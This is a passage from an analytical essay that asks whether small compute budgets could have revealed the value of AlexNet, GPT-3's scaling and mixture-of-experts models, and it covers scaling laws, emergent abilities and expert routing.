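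As the networks grew, error fell from 0.49% with 1.3 million weights to 0.46% with 3.3 million, 0.41% with 6.7 million and 0.35% with 12.1 million. A fifth network, with more layers and 8.9 million weights, was an exception at 0.44%. The best published figure had been 0.39%, from a convolutional network with pre-training. The improvement amounts to four digits out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. The more important result is that plain deep networks could compete at all, since many researchers had believed they did not work. The largest network trained for 114.5 hours, and Cireşan and colleagues estimated that training big networks on ordinary processors was nearly impossible.

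### AlexNet

AlexNet's entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest was the experiment that convinced the field. ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs, which online workers sorted into about 22,000 categories. The contest's training set contained 1.2 million of these photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test image, and its answer counted as an error if the correct category was not among them.

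AlexNet had 60 million parameters in eight layers. The first five were convolutional, and in the last three, each unit took input from every unit in the previous layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network between two GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for video games, because it did not fit in one card's three gigabytes of memory. Training made about 90 passes through the images and took five to six days.

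Overfitting was still a serious problem, even with 1.2 million images, so the team trained on random patches of each photograph and their mirror images. They also used dropout, which randomly disabled half the units in some layers during training so that no unit could rely on particular others. To speed up training, they replaced the usual activation function, whose output levels off at both ends, with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged.

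The entry had an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on hand-designed features. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million photographs. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error of 18.2%, so the extra data and the averaging account for only a small part of the lead. A network with half as many filters, trained on one card, had an error only 1.2 percentage points higher than the full network's. Within a year or two, most computer vision researchers had switched to deep networks.

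AlexNet's published dimensions imply that training it took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. A forward pass on one image takes about 720 million multiplications, training takes about 6 FLOP for each of those, and the network made 90 passes through 1.2 million images. The total is about seven million times the compute used to train LeCun's 1989 network. GPT-3 used more than 600,000 times as much as AlexNet.

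### Rebuilding the 1989 network

Networks in 2012 had better methods, more data and more compute than networks in 1989, so AlexNet's victory cannot show how much each contributed. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to separate their effects by rebuilding the 1989 network. The original images were lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size. He then made one change after another while keeping the network about as small as the original.

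| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Modern loss function and training algorithm | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| The same, plus slightly shifted copies of the images | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| The same, plus dropout and ReLU | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods, more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| Modern methods, more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Better methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, and more data alone removed about a third. Training the original version for longer hardly helped, and extra compute became useful only with better methods or more data. The version with all the modern methods needed nearly four times as much training as the original, and the version with only more data needed about 30 times as much.

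Someone with the right knowledge could therefore have made either improvement in 1989, given 12 days or about three months on the same workstation. Karpathy's laptop finished the original three-day run in 90 seconds. He expected further large gains to need a bigger network, which he did not build, so his experiment provides little evidence about the part of progress that depended most on compute.

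Karpathy's results support the objection that early networks lacked methods as well as machines. Cireşan and colleagues' results are evidence against it, since they set a record with an old activation function and simple random starting weights. Some methods may matter more in larger networks, which would help reconcile these results. Karpathy found that ReLU alone did not noticeably help his tiny network. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a four-layer network trained on small photographs reached a given training error six times faster with ReLU than with the older function. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet without ReLU.

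ReLU's benefit showed up in a fairly small test. A researcher with little compute could have found it, and would have gained more from it than one with plenty.

### Sutton's lesson and Hooker's lottery

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He says researchers usually work as if the available compute were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But compute keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in a little more than the length of a typical project. Andy Matuschak's notes on the essay list its examples as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, the level rule is biased against the ideas that will matter, because it compares methods at today's compute.

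Hooker (2020) draws a different lesson from similar history in *The Hardware Lottery*, arguing that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and that a good idea that does not suit them can look like a failure. Neural networks needed a processor that could do many multiplications at once, and the GPU, which met that need, had been developed for graphics. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to AlexNet, which it treats as the point where deep learning began to benefit from GPUs.

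The two arguments have different consequences for rationing. Sutton's implies that researchers should favour methods that can absorb more compute, even when those methods currently perform worse. If Hooker is right, this policy will favour whatever runs well on current chips, and some of the ideas it drops may be just as good. AlexNet's success doesn't settle which argument is right, because nobody knows what another method would have achieved with hardware made for it. Sutton's examples also have a selection effect, since all of them are cases where compute won. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence the hardware lottery by developing methods for hardware that is not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it.

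Both arguments largely leave out labelled data. Krizhevsky and colleagues called ImageNet the essential missing ingredient, even though they had every reason to stress their own methods and hardware. More compute would not have produced the dataset, and without it a network of AlexNet's size would have overfitted badly.

### A verdict for 1995 and for 2010

If AlexNet is the decisive run, the test budget is about 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP, more computation than a researcher in 1995 could have done. The workstation that trained the 1989 network would have needed about 600 years. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, so a machine of the same price in 1995 would have needed roughly 10 to 40 years. Even the 0.1% budget would have taken at least a year.

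The 1995 researcher therefore has to judge from results on digits. Under the level rule, the verdict depends on the dataset. On the postal digits, the support vector machine was better and faster, so the researcher drops networks. On the 60,000 digits of MNIST, LeNet 5 was slightly better, so the researcher keeps them. The slope rule gives a clearer answer, because the smallest of three networks did worse than the support vector machine, the middle one matched it and the largest did better. This evidence is weak, since the largest network also benefited from distorted images, but it is enough to keep the idea. The researcher could not have predicted from these results that networks would one day win on photographs by ten percentage points.

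By 2010 researchers had enough compute to run the test. On Cireşan and colleagues' card, 1% of AlexNet's compute amounts to about 44 hours, roughly the time their network with 3.3 million weights took. That network's error of 0.46% was worse than the published record. Under the level rule, a researcher would drop large plain networks at 1% and keep them at 10%, which is enough compute to train the best of the five. The slope rule would also need more than 1%, because the three smallest networks together took 134 hours. At 10%, a researcher using it would keep the idea, based on differences of a few digits in 10,000. However, the published record belonged to a convolutional network, so a researcher judging neural networks in general had no reason to drop them by 2010 under either rule.

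Photographs would have been a harder test. With a strict limit of 1% of AlexNet's compute, the idea would have failed on the problem that made it famous. The winner of the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, had an error of 28.2%. With 1% of its compute, AlexNet would not have completed a single pass through the images, and its error would almost certainly have been higher than that. A smaller network would have made better use of the compute, but probably not well enough to win. With 10%, or nine passes, AlexNet could have won or lost.

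Such a limit would have stopped AlexNet's training run, on two gaming cards, after about 80 minutes. The cards sold for around $500 each when new, and the full run took less than a week. Sutskever has since cited AlexNet as evidence that research does not need the largest computers. Training on ImageNet soon became even cheaper. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) describes a run that cost $25 on rented machines. AlexNet's training compute would cost about a dollar at the rental rate that puts GPT-3's at $700,000.

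This work mainly required human labour and time. Banko and Brill estimated that labelling a billion words by hand with their parts of speech would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. ImageNet needed fewer labels, but Fei-Fei Li and others still had to put a very large effort into it, with no guarantee that any program could make use of it. LeCun and a few others also had to keep developing convolutional networks through years when the field had little interest in them. As late as 2012, a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

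## Scaling language models up to GPT-3

By 2019 most researchers accepted that neural networks worked, but they disagreed about how much just making them larger would improve them. That year OpenAI presented GPT-2, a transformer language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with nearly the same design and the same training task, but more than a hundred times as many parameters and roughly a hundred times as much compute.

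Scaling up to GPT-3 differed from the transformer and AlexNet because it involved almost no new method. At equal compute, GPT-3's recipe performs about as well as GPT-2's, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 1 at any scale, and a test of efficiency would show little improvement. A researcher with a small budget would instead have to judge from small models whether a very large one would be worth the cost.

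### What researchers knew beforehand

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls as the training set grows. They used roughly 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power of the number of training examples. The exponents were mostly between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times as much data cut the error by between 15% and 55%.

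The power law held only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With very few examples, a model did little better than guessing, and error began to fall steadily only with more data. With enough examples, error would eventually stop falling. If a test uses too little data, the model may therefore do little better than guessing, and researchers can't estimate the slope from the result. Hestness and colleagues also found that better architectures lowered the error curve without making it steeper, but later comparisons of LSTMs and transformers contradict this.

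These curves mainly described the effect of more data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) noted that nobody had yet described the effect of model size in a way that could predict a larger model's error. Kaplan and colleagues did this for language in January 2020, using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, given enough text. The network's shape, such as its depth and width, made little difference, so a much larger model would not need a long search for the right one. The team saw no sign that the trend was levelling off at the largest sizes. Training the largest model for the study's standard length would have taken about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.4% of GPT-3's compute.

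Nobody knew whether the trend would hold over the next two orders of magnitude, or what a lower loss would be good for. GPT-2 could attempt a task from written instructions alone, but usually did badly. It correctly answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

Other groups had already built larger models, with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and some of the results looked discouraging. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the record rose by only 1.5 percentage points when models grew from 8 to 17 billion parameters. In early 2020, Yonatan Bisk and others cited this small gain as a reason for the field to stop relying on ever more hardware and data.

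### Eight models and one very large bill

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 and seven smaller models on the same mixture of text to isolate the effect of size. The only notable change from GPT-2's design was the use of sparse attention in some layers. The text totaled about 500 billion tokens, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team filtered for quality. They sampled the better sources more often, so GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the Common Crawl text.

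VentureBeat, a technology news site, estimated that training GPT-3 cost $12 million. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen estimated about $5 million in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Renting the same amount of compute now would cost about $700,000.

The usual way to apply a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead used few-shot learning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They put 10 to 100 worked examples into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, and then added a new question. In the zero-shot version, the prompt contains only an instruction. If few-shot learning worked well, one model could handle many tasks without being retrained.

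The table gives few-shot accuracy, in per cent, on addition and two other tasks. In one, the model must recover a word that has a random symbol inserted between each pair of adjacent letters. The other, TriviaQA, consists of general-knowledge questions.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Removing symbols | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
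| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16.3 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 26.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 11.0 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |

### The view from 1.3 billion parameters

One percent of GPT-3's training compute is enough to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model. A researcher who stopped there would have seen a model that could answer a fair number of trivia questions but could not add. Trivia scores had risen with each increase in model size, while accuracy had barely improved on two-digit addition and had not improved on three-digit addition.

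The low scores would also have been hard to interpret, because they did not show which tasks a larger model would be able to do. Brown and colleagues included a task in which the model has to read a word spelled backwards. The 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 0.2% of these and 0.6% of the three-digit additions. The largest model solved 80% of the additions but only 0.4% of the reversed words.

On LAMBADA, the researcher would have stopped one model size too early to see a large gain from examples in the prompt. Examples lowered the accuracy of the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 63.6% to 57.0%, but raised that of the next model, with 2.7 billion parameters, from 67.1% to 78.1%. The record was 68.0%, held by Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Training the 2.7-billion-parameter model takes 1.5% of GPT-3's compute.

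On one measure, though, most of the improvement had come by 350 million parameters. Brown and colleagues asked about 80 people per model to distinguish short news articles written by the model from real ones, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 76% of the time with the smallest model, 62% with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 52% with GPT-3.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

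The loss behaved as Kaplan and colleagues had predicted. Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude of compute and found only a slight departure from it, if any. But some skills did not improve as smoothly as the loss. Training GPT-3 took 132 times as much compute as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which by Kaplan and colleagues' law should lower the loss by only about 22%. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 1% for the smaller model to 80% for GPT-3.

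*The Scaling Hypothesis* offers a possible mechanism. A small network lowers its loss most easily by memorising common phrases and facts. With enough text and parameters, learning a general procedure for addition becomes a more efficient way to predict the next token, because memorising every sum on the web would take far too much capacity. Learning from examples in the prompt could arise in the same way, because many passages on the web continue a pattern set earlier in the text. This is a conjecture, but Brown and colleagues found some support for the part about arithmetic. They searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which is an error of calculation rather than memory.

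In 2022 Jason Wei and others collected many such cases, including GPT-3's arithmetic, and called them emergent abilities. They defined these as abilities that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If they are right, no test at 1% of the compute could have revealed what GPT-3 would do.

Rylan Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that the jumps come largely from the scoring. An addition answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a three-digit answer right with probability p³, which is under 1% when p is 0.2 and 80% when p is 0.93. When Schaeffer and others gave GPT-3 models partial credit for partly correct arithmetic answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92%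 of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

The scoring method seems to explain part of the jump in Brown and colleagues' figures. Taking the cube root of the three-digit addition scores gives a rough accuracy per digit, which is about 11% for the smallest model, 18% at 1.3 billion parameters, 21% at 6.7 billion, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. Guessing would give 10%. By this measure, the small models make some progress, but most of the rise still comes at the largest sizes. The calculation is crude, since about half the answers have four digits and errors on neighbouring digits are related. The largest model is also thirteen times the size of the next largest, so a fairly gradual rise between them would look like a jump.

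Multiple-choice tests pose a similar problem. On the hardest part of ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, every model below 175 billion parameters scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, while GPT-3 scored 40%. The probability that a model assigns to the right option can rise for a long time before that option becomes the most probable. Researchers who recorded those probabilities would see improvement earlier at no extra cost.

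Later work has made some jumps predictable. For GPT-4, in 2023, OpenAI forecast the success rate on a set of programming problems from much smaller models, some with a thousandth of the compute, by tracking the logarithm of the success rate. In 2024 Charlie Snell and others showed that fine-tuning on a task makes the jump appear in smaller models, which let them predict in some cases whether an ability would appear with up to four times the compute. The gap in compute between the 1.3-billion-parameter model and GPT-3 was much larger, a factor of 132. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and others added that chance may matter too. When the same model is trained from different random starting points, some runs can acquire a skill while others don't, and larger models succeed more often. Brown and colleagues reported only one model of each size, so it is impossible to tell from their results how much of the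 pattern was luck.

### How small runs gave the wrong recipe

Experiments on small models predicted GPT-3's loss well, but they also led researchers to divide compute badly between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most additional compute should go into size, with the best number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. By this estimate, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

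Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division in three ways. One was to fit this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest possible loss, the second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. Training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. For a given C, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D to C^(α/(α+β)).

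If β is larger than α in the formula, the text penalty shrinks faster than the one for size, so more of the extra compute should go into parameters. This resolves a problem raised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which notes that Kaplan and colleagues' advice seems to contradict their own exponents, 0.095 for data and 0.076 for size, since a given increase in data lowers the loss more. With those values, however, the formula would give an exponent of only 0.56 for size. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.73 from a separate fit, based on the number of training steps.

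Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods all gave exponents close to 0.5, which means parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of their data and found errors in the published fit of the formula, but a corrected fit agreed with the other two methods.

DeepMind could test the conclusion directly because it had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

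GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's compute could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, roughly twice as much text as OpenAI had prepared. Laboratories now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Beam, for example, was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter.

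Researchers have since traced the mistake to details that matter mainly in small models. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate is usually reduced gradually toward the end of training, which lowers the loss, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all runs. Losses measured partway through a run were therefore too high, which made short training look worse than it was. Tomer Porian and others tested this explanation in 2024 and found the schedule was not essential. They attributed the mistake more to the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, the computation used by the network's last layer, and the tuning of small models.

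Kaplan and colleagues' warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By Chinchilla's ratio, a model with 10 million parameters should train on only 200 million tokens, so its training would end before the warm-up did. At a low compute budget, the long warm-up hurt larger models most because they trained for the fewest steps, so the best model size appeared smaller than it was. This distortion faded as budgets grew, so the best size appeared to grow too quickly with compute.

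The way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters caused a similar distortion. They left out the embeddings, the table that gives each token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers. In GPT-3's architecture, this table makes up about 31% of the 125-million-parameter model and 0.4% of the 175-billion-parameter one, so as a small model grows, its count without embeddings rises proportionally faster than its full count. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song showed in 2024 that leaving out the embeddings, combined with the small size of the models tested, could account for much of the difference.

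Gundlach and colleagues treated Chinchilla's law as correct and calculated how much compute a laboratory would waste by following Kaplan's. This gave their estimate of a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute. The gain depends on scale, even though no exponent of the underlying law has changed, because the two recipes perform almost equally well in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested and diverge beyond it. The estimate assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recipe, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows whether they did.

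A lack of compute does not fully explain the error. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two recipes at 10^21 FLOP, and theirs was clearly better. Two runs of that size would have used less than 1% of GPT-3's compute. A researcher with the rationed budget and a reason to doubt the recipe could have corrected it before OpenAI trained GPT-3.

### The reception in 2020

Many researchers were unimpressed. A week after the paper appeared, VentureBeat reported the view that GPT-3 was a prestige project showing how far existing techniques could stretch. Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at UCLA, compared it to an oil-rich country building a very tall skyscraper, which took money and engineering but involved "no scientific advancement per se". Denny Britz, formerly of Google Brain, thought laboratories without such budgets might do better work because they had to think about why a method succeeds.

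These critics were right that GPT-3 contained few new techniques, and the benchmark results also supported them. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, while fine-tuned models had reached 89.0. Its score was only slightly above the 69.0 of a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018 with about 355 million parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing.

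Branwen drew the opposite conclusion. The scaling hypothesis, as he describes it, holds that intelligence needs only simple neural units and learning algorithms, applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. On this view, the simplicity of GPT-3's design was the important result, because the model had abilities that researchers had expected to require special machinery. Branwen admitted that he was surprised, because results from models of up to 17 billion parameters had led him to expect that the gains from scale would diminish and that models beyond 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. He also observed that the standard benchmark scores gave no reason to expect the range of writing that GPT-3 could produce.

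GPT-3 is good evidence against the claim that returns to scale were about to stop, but much weaker evidence for the full hypothesis that scaling leads to general intelligence. It is only one successful extension of the curve, and despite its size the model still failed on reversed words and sentence comparison.

Opinion soon shifted. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from more parameters and data. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes learning from a few examples as mostly absent in GPT-2. By early 2022, four other models had more than 130 billion parameters: LaMDA, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG.

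### Why others did not make the bet

Several organisations could have trained GPT-3 first. By OpenAI's estimate, DeepMind had used about half as much compute as GPT-3 needed on AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, in 2017. Google had invented the transformer, and its largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, took 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2019, about a tenth of GPT-3's total. Baidu had published power laws for language in 2017.

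Commentators at the time mostly attributed this to differences in belief. They described Google's researchers as drawn to practical work, and DeepMind as convinced that general intelligence would need many separately designed parts, some inspired by the brain. Several people at OpenAI did expect simple networks to keep improving with size. But the commentators were outsiders, and such explanations are easy to construct once the outcome is known.

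A more ordinary explanation is that the evidence favoured fine-tuning. Google's fine-tuned T5 models gave excellent results with a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and anyone comparing few-shot prompting with fine-tuning at the sizes then available would have chosen fine-tuning. A much larger model offered one system for many tasks, an advantage that the benchmarks of 2019 did not measure. OpenAI valued this enough to pay for the run, even though Brown and colleagues could say beforehand only that large gains in few-shot learning were plausible.

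### A verdict on GPT-3

Under the level rule, the researcher drops the idea because fine-tuning, the natural baseline, scores higher. At 1% of the compute, the 1.3-billion model scored 60.0 on SuperGLUE with examples in the prompt. Fine-tuned BERT-Large scored 69.0 with less than a quarter as much pretraining compute. The two scores come from different sets of questions, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. At 0.1% of the compute, the only model within that limit scored 50.2.

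At 10%, the answer depends on the test. The 13-billion model scored 66.9 on SuperGLUE, still behind BERT-Large. On trivia, it beat the plain fine-tuned version of T5's largest model, 57.5% to 50.1%, though a version with extra training for such questions reached 60.5%. On LAMBADA, it far exceeded the previous record. Even the finished GPT-3 would have failed the level rule on SuperGLUE against the best fine-tuned systems, so a larger budget alone would not have been enough. The researcher also needed to value a model that could do many tasks without retraining.

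Under the slope rule, a researcher with a 1% budget would continue. That budget covers the three smallest models, whose trivia scores rise from 7.0% to 16.3% to 26.5%. Their SuperGLUE scores also rise, from 50.2 to 56.2 to 56.8, and their loss falls as predicted, but their addition scores show no trend. Extending the trivia scores in a straight line against the logarithm of model size would predict about 85% for GPT-3, which actually scored 71%. The researcher would therefore have been right to continue but too optimistic about trivia. With a 0.1% budget, the slope rule is inconclusive.

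OpenAI's own decision was similar to this one. Kaplan and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the case for GPT-3 rested on extending their curves. But the slope rule can only show that an idea deserves more compute, not that a 22% lower loss is worth millions of dollars. At 1% of GPT-3's compute, the arithmetic scores would not have helped to justify that expense. The researcher could instead have increased the compute in stages. The 13-billion-parameter model takes about 7% of GPT-3's compute, and it got more than half of the two-digit additions right.

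## Mixture-of-experts models

Giving a dense model such as GPT-3 ten times as many parameters raises its compute per token about tenfold. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of the network on each token, so it can have many more parameters for the same compute, but it needs more memory and is harder to program and train. The design did well in fairly small tests, and many leading open models now use it, although careful experiments in 2022 suggested that its advantage would shrink and eventually disappear as models grew.

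### How the layer works

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of the feed-forward layers with a group of separate networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, describe how such a layer processes a token:

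1. The router multiplies x, the list of numbers that represents the token, by a table of learned weights. This gives one score for each expert.
2. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Expert i gets the probability pᵢ(x).
3. It sends the token to the k experts with the highest probabilities.
4. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output, Eᵢ(x), by that expert's probability and adds up the results.

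The layer's output is therefore:

y = Σ pᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

If k is 2 and the router's two highest probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the layer's output is 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. The other experts aren't run on that token, which saves compute. Training adjusts the router and the experts together. Because each probability multiplies its expert's output, training can raise the probability when that output helps the prediction and lower it when it doesn't.

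Training concentrates the work in a few experts unless the imbalance is corrected. An expert that receives more tokens early on improves faster, so the router sends it even more. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) measured this in a model with 256 experts. Without a correction, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 39.8. Adding a correction reduced the busiest expert's load to 1.14 times the average and perplexity to 35.6.

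Fedus and colleagues correct the imbalance by adding a balancing term to the loss:

α·n·Σ fᵢ·Pᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts, n·Σ fᵢ·Pᵢ is 1 if they share the work equally and 4 if one expert receives every token with a probability of one. Training can therefore reduce the loss by spreading tokens more evenly. Fedus and colleagues set the weight α to 0.01, which was large enough to balance the work quickly without interfering with the main task.

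DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token. Each token therefore takes roughly an eighteenth of the compute that a dense model of the same total size would need. Most of the parameters are in 58 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 257 experts of about 44 million parameters, for a total of about 656 billion (58 × 257 × 44 million). In each layer, one expert processes every token and the router picks 8 of the other 256, so the active experts hold about 23 billion parameters (58 × 9 × 44 million). The rest of the model has about 14.5 billion parameters and uses nearly all of them on every token.

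### From 1991 to the current open models

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. Their mixture was the whole model, and every expert ran on every input, so the design saved no compute. In 2013 David Eigen, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Ilya Sutskever stacked two mixtures as layers of a deeper network and tested the network on speech sounds and distorted handwritten digits. They mentioned only in their conclusion that running a few experts at a time might save compute.

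Shazeer and colleagues put that suggestion into practice at Google in 2017. They placed a mixture-of-experts layer between two LSTM layers and built versions with up to 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters. On a benchmark of news sentences, the large model that used the least compute reached a perplexity of 34.1, compared with 34.7 for the best published LSTM after the same number of passes through the text. It trained for 15 hours on 16 graphics cards, while the LSTM took 59 hours on 32 of the same cards, almost eight times as many card-hours. Based on the cards' measured speed, the whole run used about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, only slightly more than AlexNet's training.

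Google researchers then added mixture-of-experts layers to the transformer. Fedus and colleagues credit *GShard* (2020) with a dramatic improvement in machine translation across 100 languages. Their Switch Transformer simplified routing by sending each token to only one expert. Shazeer and colleagues had conjectured that a router needed to compare at least two experts to learn, but the simpler version worked slightly better for the same training time.

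Fedus and colleagues compared their Switch models with Google's dense T5 models. A Switch model with 64 experts used the same compute per token as T5-Base, which has 223 million parameters. It took 60,000 training steps and a seventh of the time to reach the quality that T5-Base reached after 450,000 steps.

That sevenfold speed-up overstates the gain, because seven times the compute is better used to train a larger dense model than to train a small one for much longer. The same kind of Switch model was 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, which uses 3.5 times as much compute per token. A far larger Switch model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was four times as fast as the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL.

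In 2021 few laboratories used the mixture-of-experts design. Fedus and colleagues attributed this to its complexity, the difficulty of training it, the overhead of moving data between chips, and the success of dense models, which left little reason to try anything else. They cited Hooker's argument that dense models owed part of this success to hardware that suited them. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot have since built their leading models this way, as has Reflection with Beam. Microsoft AI's base model has 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active, and its router selects 8 of 512 experts.

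### What a small test can miss

A chip works efficiently when it applies the same parameters to many tokens at once. If the router sends each of b tokens to k out of n experts, each expert receives only about k·b/n tokens. With 1,024 tokens and 4 out of 256 experts, that is 16 tokens each, which leaves most of the chip idle. Shazeer and colleagues solved this by pooling the tokens from all the chips in the cluster, so that with d chips each expert receives d times as many. A researcher with a single chip cannot do this, so the design runs at its slowest.

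The experts usually sit on different chips, so the tokens have to travel between them. In Fedus and colleagues' tests, a Switch model with the same arithmetic per token as T5-Base processed 1,000 examples a second, compared with 1,600 for T5-Base. The Switch model also needed much more memory, because the chips had to store all of its roughly 7 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as T5-Base had, even though each token used only a small fraction of them.

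Training can also fail outright. When Fedus and colleagues trained a 32-expert model entirely with 16-bit numbers, which are faster to process than 32-bit ones, training diverged. Using 32-bit numbers only inside the router fixed the problem with almost no loss of speed. Early results also varied widely between runs until the team made the initial weights about three times smaller. A researcher who tried the design with the usual transformer settings could easily have concluded that it did not work. Even with these fixes, one of the largest Switch models was sometimes unstable, a problem that small tests had not revealed.

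The amount of training text matters as well, because each expert sees only part of it. If a router divides tokens evenly among 512 experts and picks 8 for each token, every expert trains on one token in 64. Training on about a billion words, Shazeer and colleagues found diminishing returns once the experts held more than a billion parameters in total. On 100 billion words, results kept improving up to 65,536 experts with 68 billion parameters, where perplexity was 39% lower than that of an LSTM with similar compute per word. Extra experts helped much less when the same training stopped after 10 billion words. Earlier work on running only parts of a network had used collections of at most 600,000 images, which Shazeer and colleagues thought far too few to train a model with millions of parameters.

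These obstacles can all be overcome without a very large training run. Shazeer and colleagues needed plenty of text, a balancing term and a program that used their graphics cards efficiently, but their successful test took less than a day. Fedus and colleagues found a benefit with as few as two experts, in models that fit on an ordinary graphics card.

### A forecast that the gain would vanish

The most thorough early study of how the benefit of routing changes with model size was *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022). Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, mainly at DeepMind, trained 168 models with between 15 million and 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts. They tried three kinds of router. One learned to assign tokens evenly, another learned by reinforcement learning, and the third followed a fixed rule based on the token's identity. They trained every model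 on 130 billion tokens.

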